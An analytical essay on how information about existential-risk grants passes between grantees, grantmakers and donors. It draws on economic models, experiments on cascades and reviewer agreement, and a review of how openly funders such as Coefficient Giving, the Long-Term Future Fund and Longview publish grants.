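How much of this applies to existential-risk work depends on *b*, which may be small. Many people took jobs in the field because they share the funders' aims, and a director who wants exactly the same decision as the funder can tell the truth. Sincere optimism is also fairly harmless if its size is known, because a funder can subtract 0.05 from the score of a director who always overrates the project by that much. The loss in the model occurs when the director and the funder want different decisions, which can happen even with shared aims if the director thinks the project deserves more than the funder would give it.

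Some directors want as much money as they can get, however good the project is. If such a director reports only on the quality of one project, the report conveys no information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, uses an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh to show how someone with this motive can still be informative. A seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so has no reason to lie about which is better, and identifying the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A director with two programmes could likewise rank them honestly while exaggerating the quality of both. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because a director with even a slight preference for one programme might rank it first whatever its quality.

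*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable evidence, which people can withhold but not falsify. Most progress reports fall somewhere between the two. The funder will eventually see some of the work, and a director who hopes for a renewal has a reputation to protect. But the prospect of renewal also discourages candour, since a frank report may lose the project its next grant. It encourages honesty most on matters the funder will find out about anyway, such as whether the team hired the researchers it promised.

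A funder can also ask two people separately. Wolitzky shows that both may tell the truth if the funder responds to conflicting accounts in a way neither likes. A director and a senior researcher might then describe a troubled project accurately, provided they had not agreed on a story first.

### When the messenger has motives too

A donor usually hears about a project from a grantmaker, who may also want to influence the donor's decision. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (*Hierarchical cheap talk*, 2013) studied chains in which everyone may distort the message for their own ends. They found that if nobody randomises, intermediaries cannot improve the information and their order makes no difference.

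Suppose that, in the three-grade example above, the grantmaker wants support to exceed quality by *c*. On hearing the bottom grade, the grantmaker expects a quality of 0.07 and would like support of 0.07 + *c*. The donor gives 0.07 if the grantmaker passes that grade on and 0.30 if the grantmaker raises it to the middle grade, so the grantmaker is honest as long as *c* is below about 0.117. A grantmaker can therefore be twice as biased as the director and still relay all three grades. At *c* = 0.15 only two grades are possible, and the reduction in the donor's expected squared error falls from 81% to 72%. When *c* is above 0.25, the grantmaker can't convey any information about quality.

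Ten grantmakers with biases below 0.117 would lose no more information than one would, whereas in the relay calculation every step lost some. When distortion is deliberate, the most biased person in the chain sets the limit and a donor gains nothing by removing anyone else, but any shortening helps if the distortion comes from carelessness. Real chains presumably contain both kinds of distortion.

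An intermediary can improve communication by randomly altering some reports. At *b* = 0.3, a director's report is worthless if it goes straight to the donor. Suppose instead that the director tells the grantmaker whether the project is strong or weak, and the grantmaker passes on a random 18% of the strong reports as weak. Some better projects now receive a weak verdict, so the donor gives more support to projects with that verdict than if all of them were weak. Support is 0.575 after a strong verdict and 0.325 after a weak one. A director whose project is worth 0.10 would like support of 0.40, which is closer to 0.325, and so admits that the project is weak, as does every director whose project is worth less than 0.15. The donor's expected squared error is 16% lower than when directors report directly.

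A grantmaker would be willing to do this if they wanted support to be 0.125 lower than the project's quality. After a strong report, they would be indifferent between passing it on and downgrading it. A stingy intermediary can thus partly offset an eager grantee. In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) proved that for any bias between expert and principal, some self-interested mediator serves the principal as well as the best neutral one.

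Donors may not often find such a person, because a grantmaker who discovered a project is likely to want it to look good, as its director does. Mechtenberg and Münster showed in *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert* that such an intermediary sometimes helps, but only if the expert could have conveyed something directly. The example also requires the grantmaker to downgrade strong reports at just the right rate, though the grantmaker gains nothing by doing so and the donor cannot check. It is evidence that a sceptical intermediary can be useful, but it would be hard to follow as a procedure.

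### Whether one approval should be enough

Even honest reviewers make mistakes, and the approval rule determines which of those mistakes lead to grants. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares approval in series, where two reviewers must both accept a project, with approval in parallel, where either can fund it. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability *p*, it passes in series with probability *p*² and in parallel with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

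Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two reviewers must agree, they fund 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. If either can fund a project alone, they fund 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones. The table applies these rates to 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and counts the benefit of a good project as 1. In one column, a bad project only wastes money worth 0.1. In the other, it does 0.5 of harm.

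| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net value if bad projects waste money | Net value if bad projects do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16.0 | 24.0 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Two, both must agree | 12.8 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| Two, either may fund | 19.2 | 40.8 | 15.1 | −1.2 |
| Two funders, each with two reviewers who must agree | 17.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 10.5 |

Letting either reviewer fund a project suits a field where missing a good project is worse than funding one that fails. With these numbers, the benefit of a good project has to be more than 5.25 times the loss from a bad one. Small grants for exploratory research could easily meet that condition. One way to apply the rule is to give regrantors independent budgets. Requiring both reviewers to agree is safer for work that could do harm, such as research that might spread dangerous knowledge about pathogens or speed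 up AI progress.

The two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree about a project. They disagree on 40 of the 100 proposals here, and 16% of those are good, compared with 20% of all proposals. A donor who hears that one reviewer approved a project and another rejected it should therefore be slightly less confident that it is good than before hearing from either.

The last row of the table is closer to how the field works, where a project needs sign-off within a funder but can apply to several funders. This arrangement passes 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts, though it takes up to four reviewers. A project that only one funder would consider gets no second chance. A funder also cannot stop a harmful project by declining it, since another may fund it. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a unit can have a veto only if it tells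 the others what it has rejected.

These gains depend on the reviewers judging independently. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half of the time, requiring both to approve passes 72% of good projects and about 20% of bad ones, instead of 64% and 9%. An approver who sees little except the investigator's write-up may defer in this way.

Reviewers also adjust their standards. Someone who knows that a colleague will check their decision can be more lenient, while a funder who suspects that others have already declined a project should be stricter. In an example from Sah and Stiglitz, reviewers chose their standards optimally and a good project gained as much as a bad one lost. Parallel approval then did better when fewer than half of the projects were good, whereas with fixed standards a poorer set of proposals had favoured approval in series. The table is therefore a guide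 only if reviewers apply the same standard under every rule.

Sah and Stiglitz set incentives aside, but incentives matter too. Reviewers who expect to be blamed for visible failures, but not for turning down good projects, will reject too many. Requiring two such reviewers to approve a project makes the problem worse.

### Who really decides

Donors often keep the right to refuse a recommended grant. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A donor with formal authority can overrule the grantmaker, but one who knows little about the options has good reason not to, because a project picked blindly could be much worse than the one recommended.

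Suppose a fully informed donor would choose the same project as the grantmaker 70% of the time, but the actual donor learns enough to choose for themselves in only 10% of cases. Out of every 100 recommendations, a fully informed donor would change 30, but this donor overrules only 3. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that the donor would agree with the grants if fully informed. Aghion and Tirole add that agents (here, grantmakers) do not propose what they expect the principal (the donor) to turn down, which lowers the rate further.

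The donor in this example gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 60%, of the value of always funding their own best option. Checking more cases may not raise that figure, because grantmakers have less reason to search hard if the donor is likely to make the decision anyway. If the grantmakers' success rate falls in proportion to the chance that the decision is left to them, a donor who becomes informed in 30% of cases instead of 10% lowers that rate from 80% to 62%, and spends more time checking but still gets about 60% of the value.

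A donor's right to overrule grantmakers can also make them share less information. In the original example, the grantmaker gets their preferred project 80% of the time if the donor is uninformed, but only 70% if the donor is informed and chooses. The grantmaker therefore has a reason to withhold background information that would help the donor investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an agent who holds formal authority has no such reason, because the principal can then only help. A donor who gives up the right to refuse grants may hear more about them, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in every extension of the model.

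Real authority shifts further towards the grantmaker when the donor is busy or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then only have time to approve it. A grant approved 12 days after the first conversation, like the one for Tsimerman's institute, leaves a donor little time to look into it. Pooled funds can have a similar effect, because each of a dozen donors gets only part of the benefit of checking the manager's choices and so may leave the checking to others.

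The donor loses less when the grantmaker shares their values. If the two would choose the same project 95% of the time, the donor in the original example gets 78% of the best possible value while still investigating only one case in ten. But the model assumes that a grantmaker who has investigated knows what each project is worth. In existential-risk work, a grantmaker who shares all of the donor's values can still be wrong about this, and the donor's approval will not correct the mistake.

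Donors who deal with the same grantmakers repeatedly have other ways to influence them. A donor can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, which leaves grantmakers with a reason to search carefully the rest of the time. A donor can also threaten to move next year's money to another fund. This requires judging the grantmaker's record rather than each project, but the threat works only on matters the donor can observe.

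## Experiments on copying, retelling and judging grants

Cascade theory predicts that sensible people will ignore their own evidence once enough others have made the same choice. Anderson and Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) by asking participants to guess which of two urns they were drawing from. Each participant privately drew a ball and then announced a guess. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but did not see the balls, and everyone who guessed correctly earned money.

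In the basic version, two-thirds of the balls in urn A were marked "a" and two-thirds of those in urn B were marked "b". A third person who had heard two guesses of A should therefore also guess A, even after drawing a "b". Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses made copying the rational choice.

### Whether people copy too much

That result left open whether people copy as often as they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind, which gave enough rounds to estimate which choice would have paid best in a wide variety of situations. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own evidence, they failed to do so more than half of the time. In those situations they earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. The average participant abandoned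 their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

Economists disagree about how strong this reluctance is. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the participants' evidence from the data instead of using the known value set by the experimenters, which could make rational behaviour look irrational. Using the true values, they still found that people copied too little, but by a significantly smaller margin.

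People who undervalue what others know lose money but help those who come later, because their choices keep revealing their own evidence. Suppose each funder's evidence about a project is right 60% of the time, and funders follow their own evidence when the odds are even. Each decision based on a funder's own evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. A funder with unfavourable evidence who sees two grants therefore faces odds of 1.5 to 1 that the project is good. A rational funder copies the grants, starting a cascade, and such cascades reach the right answer 69% of the time. Funders who require odds of 2 to 1 before going against their own evidence start copying only when grants outnumber refusals by three, or the reverse, and the group is then right 77% of the time.

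Wrong cascades among funders may therefore be rarer than the basic theory implies, if funders resemble these participants. But a participant draws a ball and knows exactly how strong that evidence is. Professional grantmakers have evidence but can only guess how good it is, and donors who have never looked at a project have no evidence of their own to weigh against others' choices. Experience may also matter. *Information Cascades* describes a version of the experiment with financial market professionals, but traders learn from prices whether they were right, and grantmakers working on existential risk have no equivalent.

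### What drops out when people retell

Participants in the urn experiments only announced a letter, so they could not garble a message. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied what happens when people pass on information in conversation. They ran 15 chains of conversations about the risks and benefits of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent, and analysed up to ten participants per chain. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views, then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on. Nobody could consult the articles again.

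The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information. In a chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30, of which 13 reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all distorted. People in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the last conversation. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of being lost at each retelling, whatever kind of information it was.

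The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, on average 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. Every chain started from the same six articles, but one came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. Two donors who hear about a project through different advisers could similarly form different ideas of what it does, even if both advisers began with the same write-up.

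The speakers' overall attitude survived better than the facts. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, with about 26% and 42% respectively remaining after three retellings, according to the fitted curves. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring material, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their initial view towards the slant of what they heard.

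That last figure gives a rough idea of how quickly the original source can lose influence. In an extreme case, a fund's managers hear a grantmaker's assessment, move 45% of the way towards it and pass on only their revised opinion. An adviser does the same with the managers' opinion, and the donor then moves 45% of the way towards the adviser's. In the donor's final opinion, the grantmaker's assessment has a weight of 9%, the managers' initial views 11%, the adviser's 25% and the donor's own 55%. More than half of the opinion the donor hears is therefore what the adviser already thought. Real conversations also carry some facts, so the loss should be smaller.

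Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated longer chains. When everyone in a chain started with the same strong view, a neutral message soon drifted towards that view and no longer affected anyone's opinion. This matters for a small field whose members share many assumptions, though the direction of the drift may differ. Participants in the experiment discussing a possible hazard exaggerated the danger, whereas intermediaries who already like a project might leave out criticisms of it first.

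A later chain experiment, whose topics included nuclear power and food additives, also found that people passed on more negative messages after hearing more negative information. Showing them the original information again did little to reduce the bias, so reading the source after a slanted summary may do little to correct a donor's view. People who knew more about the subject were less affected, which is a reason to expect smaller distortions among specialists than among the triclosan participants, none of whom knew anything useful about the chemical beforehand.

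Intermediaries also have some reason to be accurate, whereas the participants received a flat €15. Like the relay model, the experiment fits an adviser's conversation with a busy client better than a fund's internal review. Even there, it supports the modest step of giving the donor the original list of doubts in writing before anyone summarises it.

### How far reviewers agree about the same application

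Retelling would matter less if competent people who examined the same project all reached the same verdict. The best evidence on whether they do comes from scientific funding, where several reviewers often score the same proposal. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 real applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

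Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Reliability is 1 if all reviewers of an application give it the same score, and 0 if reviewers of the same application agree no more than reviewers of different applications. The reliability of a single reviewer's scores is also the expected correlation between the scores of two people who judge the same applications separately.

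A value of zero does not mean that reviewers could never tell good proposals from bad. All 25 applications eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the sample lacked the weak proposals that reviewers might have agreed to reject. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found that the reliability of one reviewer was 0.37 for 72 biomedical applications covering the full range of quality, but the estimate often fell to zero when they included only the best applications. With two or three reviewers per application, the usual statistical method can also return exactly zero when the true value is higher. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.34.

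*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of too few reviewers by using scores from 412 scientists on 48 proposals, with an average of about 26 reviewers for each. All of these proposals had also won funding. Agreement was again low but above zero, and the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2.

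Averaging helps because one reviewer's idiosyncrasies partly cancel another's. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to several sets of applications. The two Norwegian rows show the funders with the lowest and highest reliability in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders.

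| Applications | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.5 | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH proposals that all won funding eventually | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12 | 36 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 0.18 | 0.40 | 5 | 14 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 3 | 8 |
| NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2 | 6 |

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 good. To see what lower values mean for applicants, suppose two panels of three reviewers separately choose the best fifth of the same proposals, and their average scores follow a normal distribution. At a reliability of 0.61, the second panel would pick about half of the first panel's choices. At 0.20, it would pick 28% of them, compared with 20% if it chose at random.

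A fund with open applications sees proposals of every quality, and two of its grantmakers would probably agree about many of the weak ones. A donor choosing from an adviser's shortlist sees only proposals that have already passed the adviser's investigation, and reviewers agree least about proposals like these. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, with a hypothetical cut-off for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed about 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and that greater expertise made no difference.

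Expertise did not produce agreement in Norway either. Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would disagree less. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people can reasonably differ, and they may also have received the harder applications. Reviewers who examined an application in more depth disagreed slightly less. Correcting for each reviewer's average score would remove only about 1.5% of the disagreement, because very little of it came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others.

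Low agreement is common in grant review but not inevitable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* reports very high agreement among the experts who judged applications for European research fellowships. Each proposal usually had three experts, who agreed closely both before and after they met.

Even if reviewers agreed closely, they could still be wrong, because shared biases raise reliability without improving accuracy. The scientists studied by Forscher and colleagues agreed most about the investigator, possibly because they could count earlier grants and publications. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on the measure, to reach a reliability of even 0.5. A funder that wanted its grantmakers to agree could have them concentrate on track records, but it would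 then tend to pass over newcomers with good ideas.

Reliability limits how accurate scores can be. An average score's correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. That maximum is 0.45 for a reliability of 0.20 and 0.78 for a reliability of 0.61. Only follow-up studies can show whether review scores predict later results.

#### What discussion does to disagreement

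Funders often try to resolve disagreements in a meeting. To test how well this works, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, had four panels, with 42 experienced NIH reviewers in all, discuss applications from the same pool of 25. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, although the researchers had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together.

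Panel members came to agree with others on their own panel, perhaps partly because they corrected one another's use of the scale, for example by remarking that someone's written criticisms were harsher than the score. Panels that did this more converged more, but a comparison of only four panels is weak evidence about the cause.

A donor should therefore treat a committee's unanimous verdict as roughly one opinion, unless the members recorded their views beforehand. The comparison between panels also suggests that a funder can learn more about how uncertain a decision is from two groups of three that don't confer with each other than from six people in one meeting.

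A grantmaker's investigation could be more reliable than an NIH review, because an NIH reviewer judges only a written proposal. But when one investigator and one approver decide a grant, very few judgments are averaged, so the result may depend a good deal on which investigator handled the application.

### Lead gifts as signals of quality

Small donors often have no reviewer of their own, but they can see that a large donor has given. Lise Vesterlund (2003), in *The Informational Value of Sequential Fundraising*, modelled why a charity might announce such a lead gift. In her model, the lead donor can pay to find out how good the charity is, and later donors infer its quality from the gift.

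In a small example, two donors each have a dollar, which is worth 1 to its owner if kept. Each dollar given to a project is worth 1.6 to each donor if the project is good, 0.7 if it is middling and nothing if it is useless. The three cases are equally likely, and only the lead donor knows which is true. On this basis the second donor expects a return of 0.77 and keeps the dollar. If the lead donor gives first, in public, the second donor concludes that the project is good or middling. That raises the expected return to 1.15, so the second donor gives too.

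A gift to a middling project would return only 0.7 by itself, but the lead donor can foresee that it will bring in a second dollar, so they give and get 1.4. If both donors had known that the project was middling, each would have kept their dollar and ended up with 1. The lead gift raises more money than full information would have and leaves both donors better off. But the second donor learns only that the project is not useless, because a lead donor who wants others to join in has a reason to make the same gift to middling projects as to good ones.

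Dean Karlan and John List (2020) tested the signalling idea with a charity that fights poverty in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* In one mailing, they told some previous donors that the Gates Foundation would match their gifts, and did not mention a match to others. The match brought in more money, but the increase could have come from the foundation's name, the matching itself, or both. In another mailing, to people who had not given to the charity before, they offered some a match from the Gates Foundation and others a match from an unnamed donor. The Gates Foundation match raised more, and the difference persisted after the matching offer had ended.

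Karlan and List favour the explanation that the foundation's support signals quality. Both offers included matching money, so the match itself cannot explain the difference. The lasting effect also fits a change in what people believed about the charity. But a famous name can also attract attention, make the matching offer more credible or appeal to people who like to give alongside Bill Gates. A cleaner test would compare the Gates Foundation with a donor who is equally famous but known to have no expertise in poverty. If both names worked equally well, trust in the foundation's judgement would explain little of the effect.

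In Vesterlund's model, a lead gift is a useful signal because the lead donor has investigated the charity. If the lead donor relied on an adviser, and that adviser mentions the gift to other clients, those clients may count the adviser's opinion twice. The charity could prevent this by naming whoever examined its work when it announces the gift.

### Which findings carry over to existential-risk funding

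People in the urn experiments gave too little weight to others' choices, whereas recipients of the Gates letter responded to the Gates name. These findings are compatible if people defer more when they have less evidence of their own. Urn participants had drawn a ball themselves, while people who opened a letter from an unfamiliar charity had almost no evidence about it. If so, donors are more likely than grantmakers to defer too much, although no experiment has compared the two groups directly.

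The findings on talking are harder to reconcile with theory. In the cascade model, funders who share their evidence do much better than those who see only each other's decisions. But the triclosan participants passed on their attitudes more faithfully than their evidence, and the NIH panels reached agreement that other panels did not share. Talking seems to help only if it conveys the evidence itself, which is another reason for funders to write down their estimates before they meet.

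None of these experiments combined the main features of existential-risk funding: experts who trained together, large stakes and outcomes that nobody observes. The urn experiments gave people independent evidence by design, so they could not show what happens when everyone has read the same papers. They also paid participants only a few dollars for a correct guess, while a grantmaker may direct millions and have a career to protect. The NIH reviewers were experts with similar training, but their scores had no effect on anyone's funding, and the researchers did not compare these reviewers with reviewers from another field.

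Larger stakes could make grantmakers investigate more carefully, or make it safer for them to agree with colleagues, since a mistake that everyone made is easier to excuse. The second effect is probably stronger when outcomes can't be observed. In urn experiments, participants lose money if copying others leads them to the wrong answer. But if nobody will find out whether a grant reduced the risk, a grantmaker's reputation depends more on what colleagues think of the decision now.

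A large funder could test part of this at modest cost by having pairs of grantmakers score 100 applications without conferring, and then comparing the scores. If a single grantmaker's reliability were 0.3, 100 applications would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.2, which would distinguish near-random judgements from fairly consistent ones. Adding an outsider with different training to each pair would help to show whether grantmakers agree because of what they see in a project or because of what they learned together.

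## What funders publish, and what an outside evaluator can check

Few donors could run a test like that, but any donor can read what funders publish. The useful facts are who received how much, why the funder chose them, what doubts it had, whom it turned down and how the work went. As of late 2026, most large funders disclose at least some grant amounts. Far fewer give reasons, and they seldom describe doubts, rejections or results.

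### Amounts and recipients

Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants. It publishes almost all of them, according to *Our process for publishing grant pages*, a policy from when it was called Open Philanthropy. However, some of the largest are missing. Manifund lists three: the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. They total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, but by the autumn its two relevant funds had listed only $287 million for the whole year.

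Coefficient announced all three of these grants itself, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms of the largest. Of that $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Coefficient's September post has one sentence on the grant, which mentions high conviction but no doubts. A donor can learn more about the payment terms than about why an investigator thought the grant was a good use of the money.

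The gaps may only be delays. Open Philanthropy sometimes held back a grant page because the grantee asked it to wait or because it had a backlog. Coefficient also keeps adding older grants, and it apparently moves others, since one fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September. According to Inside Philanthropy, outsiders cannot tell whether the grant databases of Steve and Connie Ballmer and of MacKenzie Scott are complete, because these donors give through companies and donor-advised funds instead of foundations.

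The table shows where other funders stood on 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's bulletin.

| Funder | What a donor could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommended grants in the main round, and how much each funder pays | Names of two of the twelve recommenders |
| OpenAI Foundation | An approximate total for AI resilience | Any list of those grants |
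| Longview Philanthropy | Grants from its public fund | Totals for its private funds |
| Astralis Foundation | Some grantees' names | Totals on its own website |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators, some funders and an expected total of $45 million | The first round's grants, though at least one grantee had announced its own |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Running totals, and grants made through Manifund | Most individual grants; Manifund could itemise 9% of the estimated total |
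| BlueDot Impact | A running count and total | Figures for its newer seed grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | Its policy and staff | All of its grants |

Longview Philanthropy reported publicly on only a small part of its work. Its Emerging Challenges Fund was open to anyone and received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). For each of the fund's grants, Longview published the amount, a summary, the grantee's track record and an account of how the project was supposed to reduce risk. It also published updates on the previous year's grants. But the $1.5 million was only 2% of the more than $75 million that Longview directed that year. Most of the rest came from major donors, to whom Longview makes its case privately.

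### How written reasons became rarer

The Long-Term Future Fund once published much more. In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), its managers explained 21 grants worth $875,150, mostly under their own names. One of them, Oliver Habryka, tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend. He recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student, Alex Turner, because he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought public criticism. He doubted that Turner's line of research would make much progress on the central problems, but he mostly deferred on that question to researchers he trusted. He thought he would have refused the grant or made it smaller without their endorsement. A donor who later heard the same researchers praise Turner would know not to count their opinion twice.

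Weaker explanations also helped readers judge the managers. Alex Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for three grants: the research was promising, and he learned a lot whenever he talked with the applicant. He also disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of the three applicants. A sceptical donor could see how much these grants depended on personal acquaintance.

The managers even listed two grants they had recommended but the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the fund, had not approved. One application did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and the Centre declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded the other before the Centre had reached a decision.

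Later reports covered many more grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 327 grants over 16 months. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covered 141 over the next 11 months but described only six of them, with a warning that these were probably unrepresentative. The six received 6% of the money. About a quarter of the money went to grantees who had asked for anonymity or for no public report.

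The few published descriptions were candid. One covered a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for the AI safety field. The main investigator strongly supported it, and it passed a vote although two other managers who examined it closely were unconvinced. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund tended to support a project if one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because it was looking for occasional large successes.

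The managers also published acceptance rates, which fell from 37% to 19% of all applications between the two periods. A donor can tell from these rates how selective the fund was, but not whether it had refused a project that another funder was now recommending. As the calculation with six funders showed, a donor needs to know about refusals as well as endorsements.

The fund has published no narrative report since the one covering the period to March 2024. Its later grants appear in a database that, according to EA Funds' description at launch, lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and amount. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. For the new fund, EA Funds plans quarterly reports that explain a representative selection of grants and give totals that include private grants. It expects to publish the first before the end of 2026 and has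 asked donors to judge the new fund by those reports instead of its launch announcement.

Coefficient had stopped publishing in-depth accounts of its grants by default much earlier. Until September 2016 it published one for most grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*.

### The case for publishing less

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, distinguished between sharing lessons and explaining every decision fully enough for outsiders to criticise it. Open Philanthropy considered full explanation right for GiveWell, which exists mainly to advise the public and offers its transparency as a reason to follow its advice. Open Philanthropy's own mission was to give money well and share what it learned. This contrast with GiveWell was more convincing when Open Philanthropy mainly allocated one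 couple's fortune. Now called Coefficient, it asks outside donors to rely on its recommendations, as GiveWell does. Large donors can question its staff privately, but a small donor who treats a Coefficient grant as a sign of quality cannot.

Writing also takes time. EA Funds called its old reports excellent but found them time-consuming. The time matters most for small grants. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, and spending an hour explaining each of the 1,276 would take one person 32 working weeks. Even a month of writing would be little work relative to the size of a $160 million grant.

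Publishing some information could hurt people or projects. Open Philanthropy's policy gives as examples grantees who live under governments that target charity workers, and political projects whose opponents could use the details to prepare a response. Individuals also have a claim to privacy. Anyone, including a future employer, can still find out which grantee Habryka felt least confident about in 2019. Since 2023, Coefficient has left the recipient's name off most of its pages about grants to individuals.

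Publication may also lead funders to favour projects that are easy to defend. Longview's public fund made only grants that its donors could understand. Townsend acknowledged in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023) that such a rule can exclude valuable projects that are hard to explain. A funder that has to justify every grant might also publish the most respectable argument instead of its real one.

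These are good reasons to withhold some names and details, but funders also leave out things they could safely publish. Townsend examined the Longview fund for Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds to donors. In almost every case where he could see Longview's internal reasoning, it included possible harms or other arguments against the grant. The fund's public reports did not mention these. Giving What We Can had written those reports, and Townsend accepted much of the blame on its behalf. He also found that the documents Longview gave donors generally contained fewer considerations than its staff had weighed.

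Linch Zhang, the main author of the Long-Term Future Fund's last report, also came to doubt the value of secrecy. Zhang suspected that some grantees wanted anonymity only because having a public funding source can be annoying, and thought this created "a worse epistemic environment overall". At least one other manager disagreed. A fund can reduce the problem by describing anonymous grants in general terms that don't identify anyone. Zhang did this for a $17,000 biosecurity project, and disclosed having relied on advisers more than was comfortable.

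### How Giving What We Can checks evaluators

A donor who cannot see confidential files can rely on someone who has. Until 2023, Giving What We Can chose which charity evaluators and grantmakers to follow largely by their reputation and stated approach. It then began evaluating them, and it now uses the results to decide which to recommend and which should advise its own pooled funds.

Its researchers first list their questions and ask the organisation for documents. They then choose the questions whose answers would change their decision, such as whether a fund's scoring system tracks how much good an extra dollar does. They show the organisation these questions and share their thinking as they investigate. This lets the organisation correct mistakes, but it also reveals what the researchers are looking for.

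In the first round, the researchers spent only about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and internal discussion. They chose two evaluators in each cause area. For existential and other catastrophic risks, they chose the Long-Term Future Fund, to which many of Giving What We Can's donors already gave, and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Six of the 16 fundraising organisations that Giving What We Can surveyed had said they might follow Longview if it received a favourable review.

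Townsend and a colleague saw almost the full case for several of the Longview fund's grants, and Longview's communications to donors about the others. They also received some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, along with internal procedures and a list of advisers. Longview had removed some sensitive details. They saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then declined, so they could say little about how it rejects proposals.

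They also had conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it and handled its publicity, a role it gave up partway through the evaluation. Giving What We Can and Longview were also both part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all of this, and he was criticizing his own employer when he called the fund's reports one-sided.

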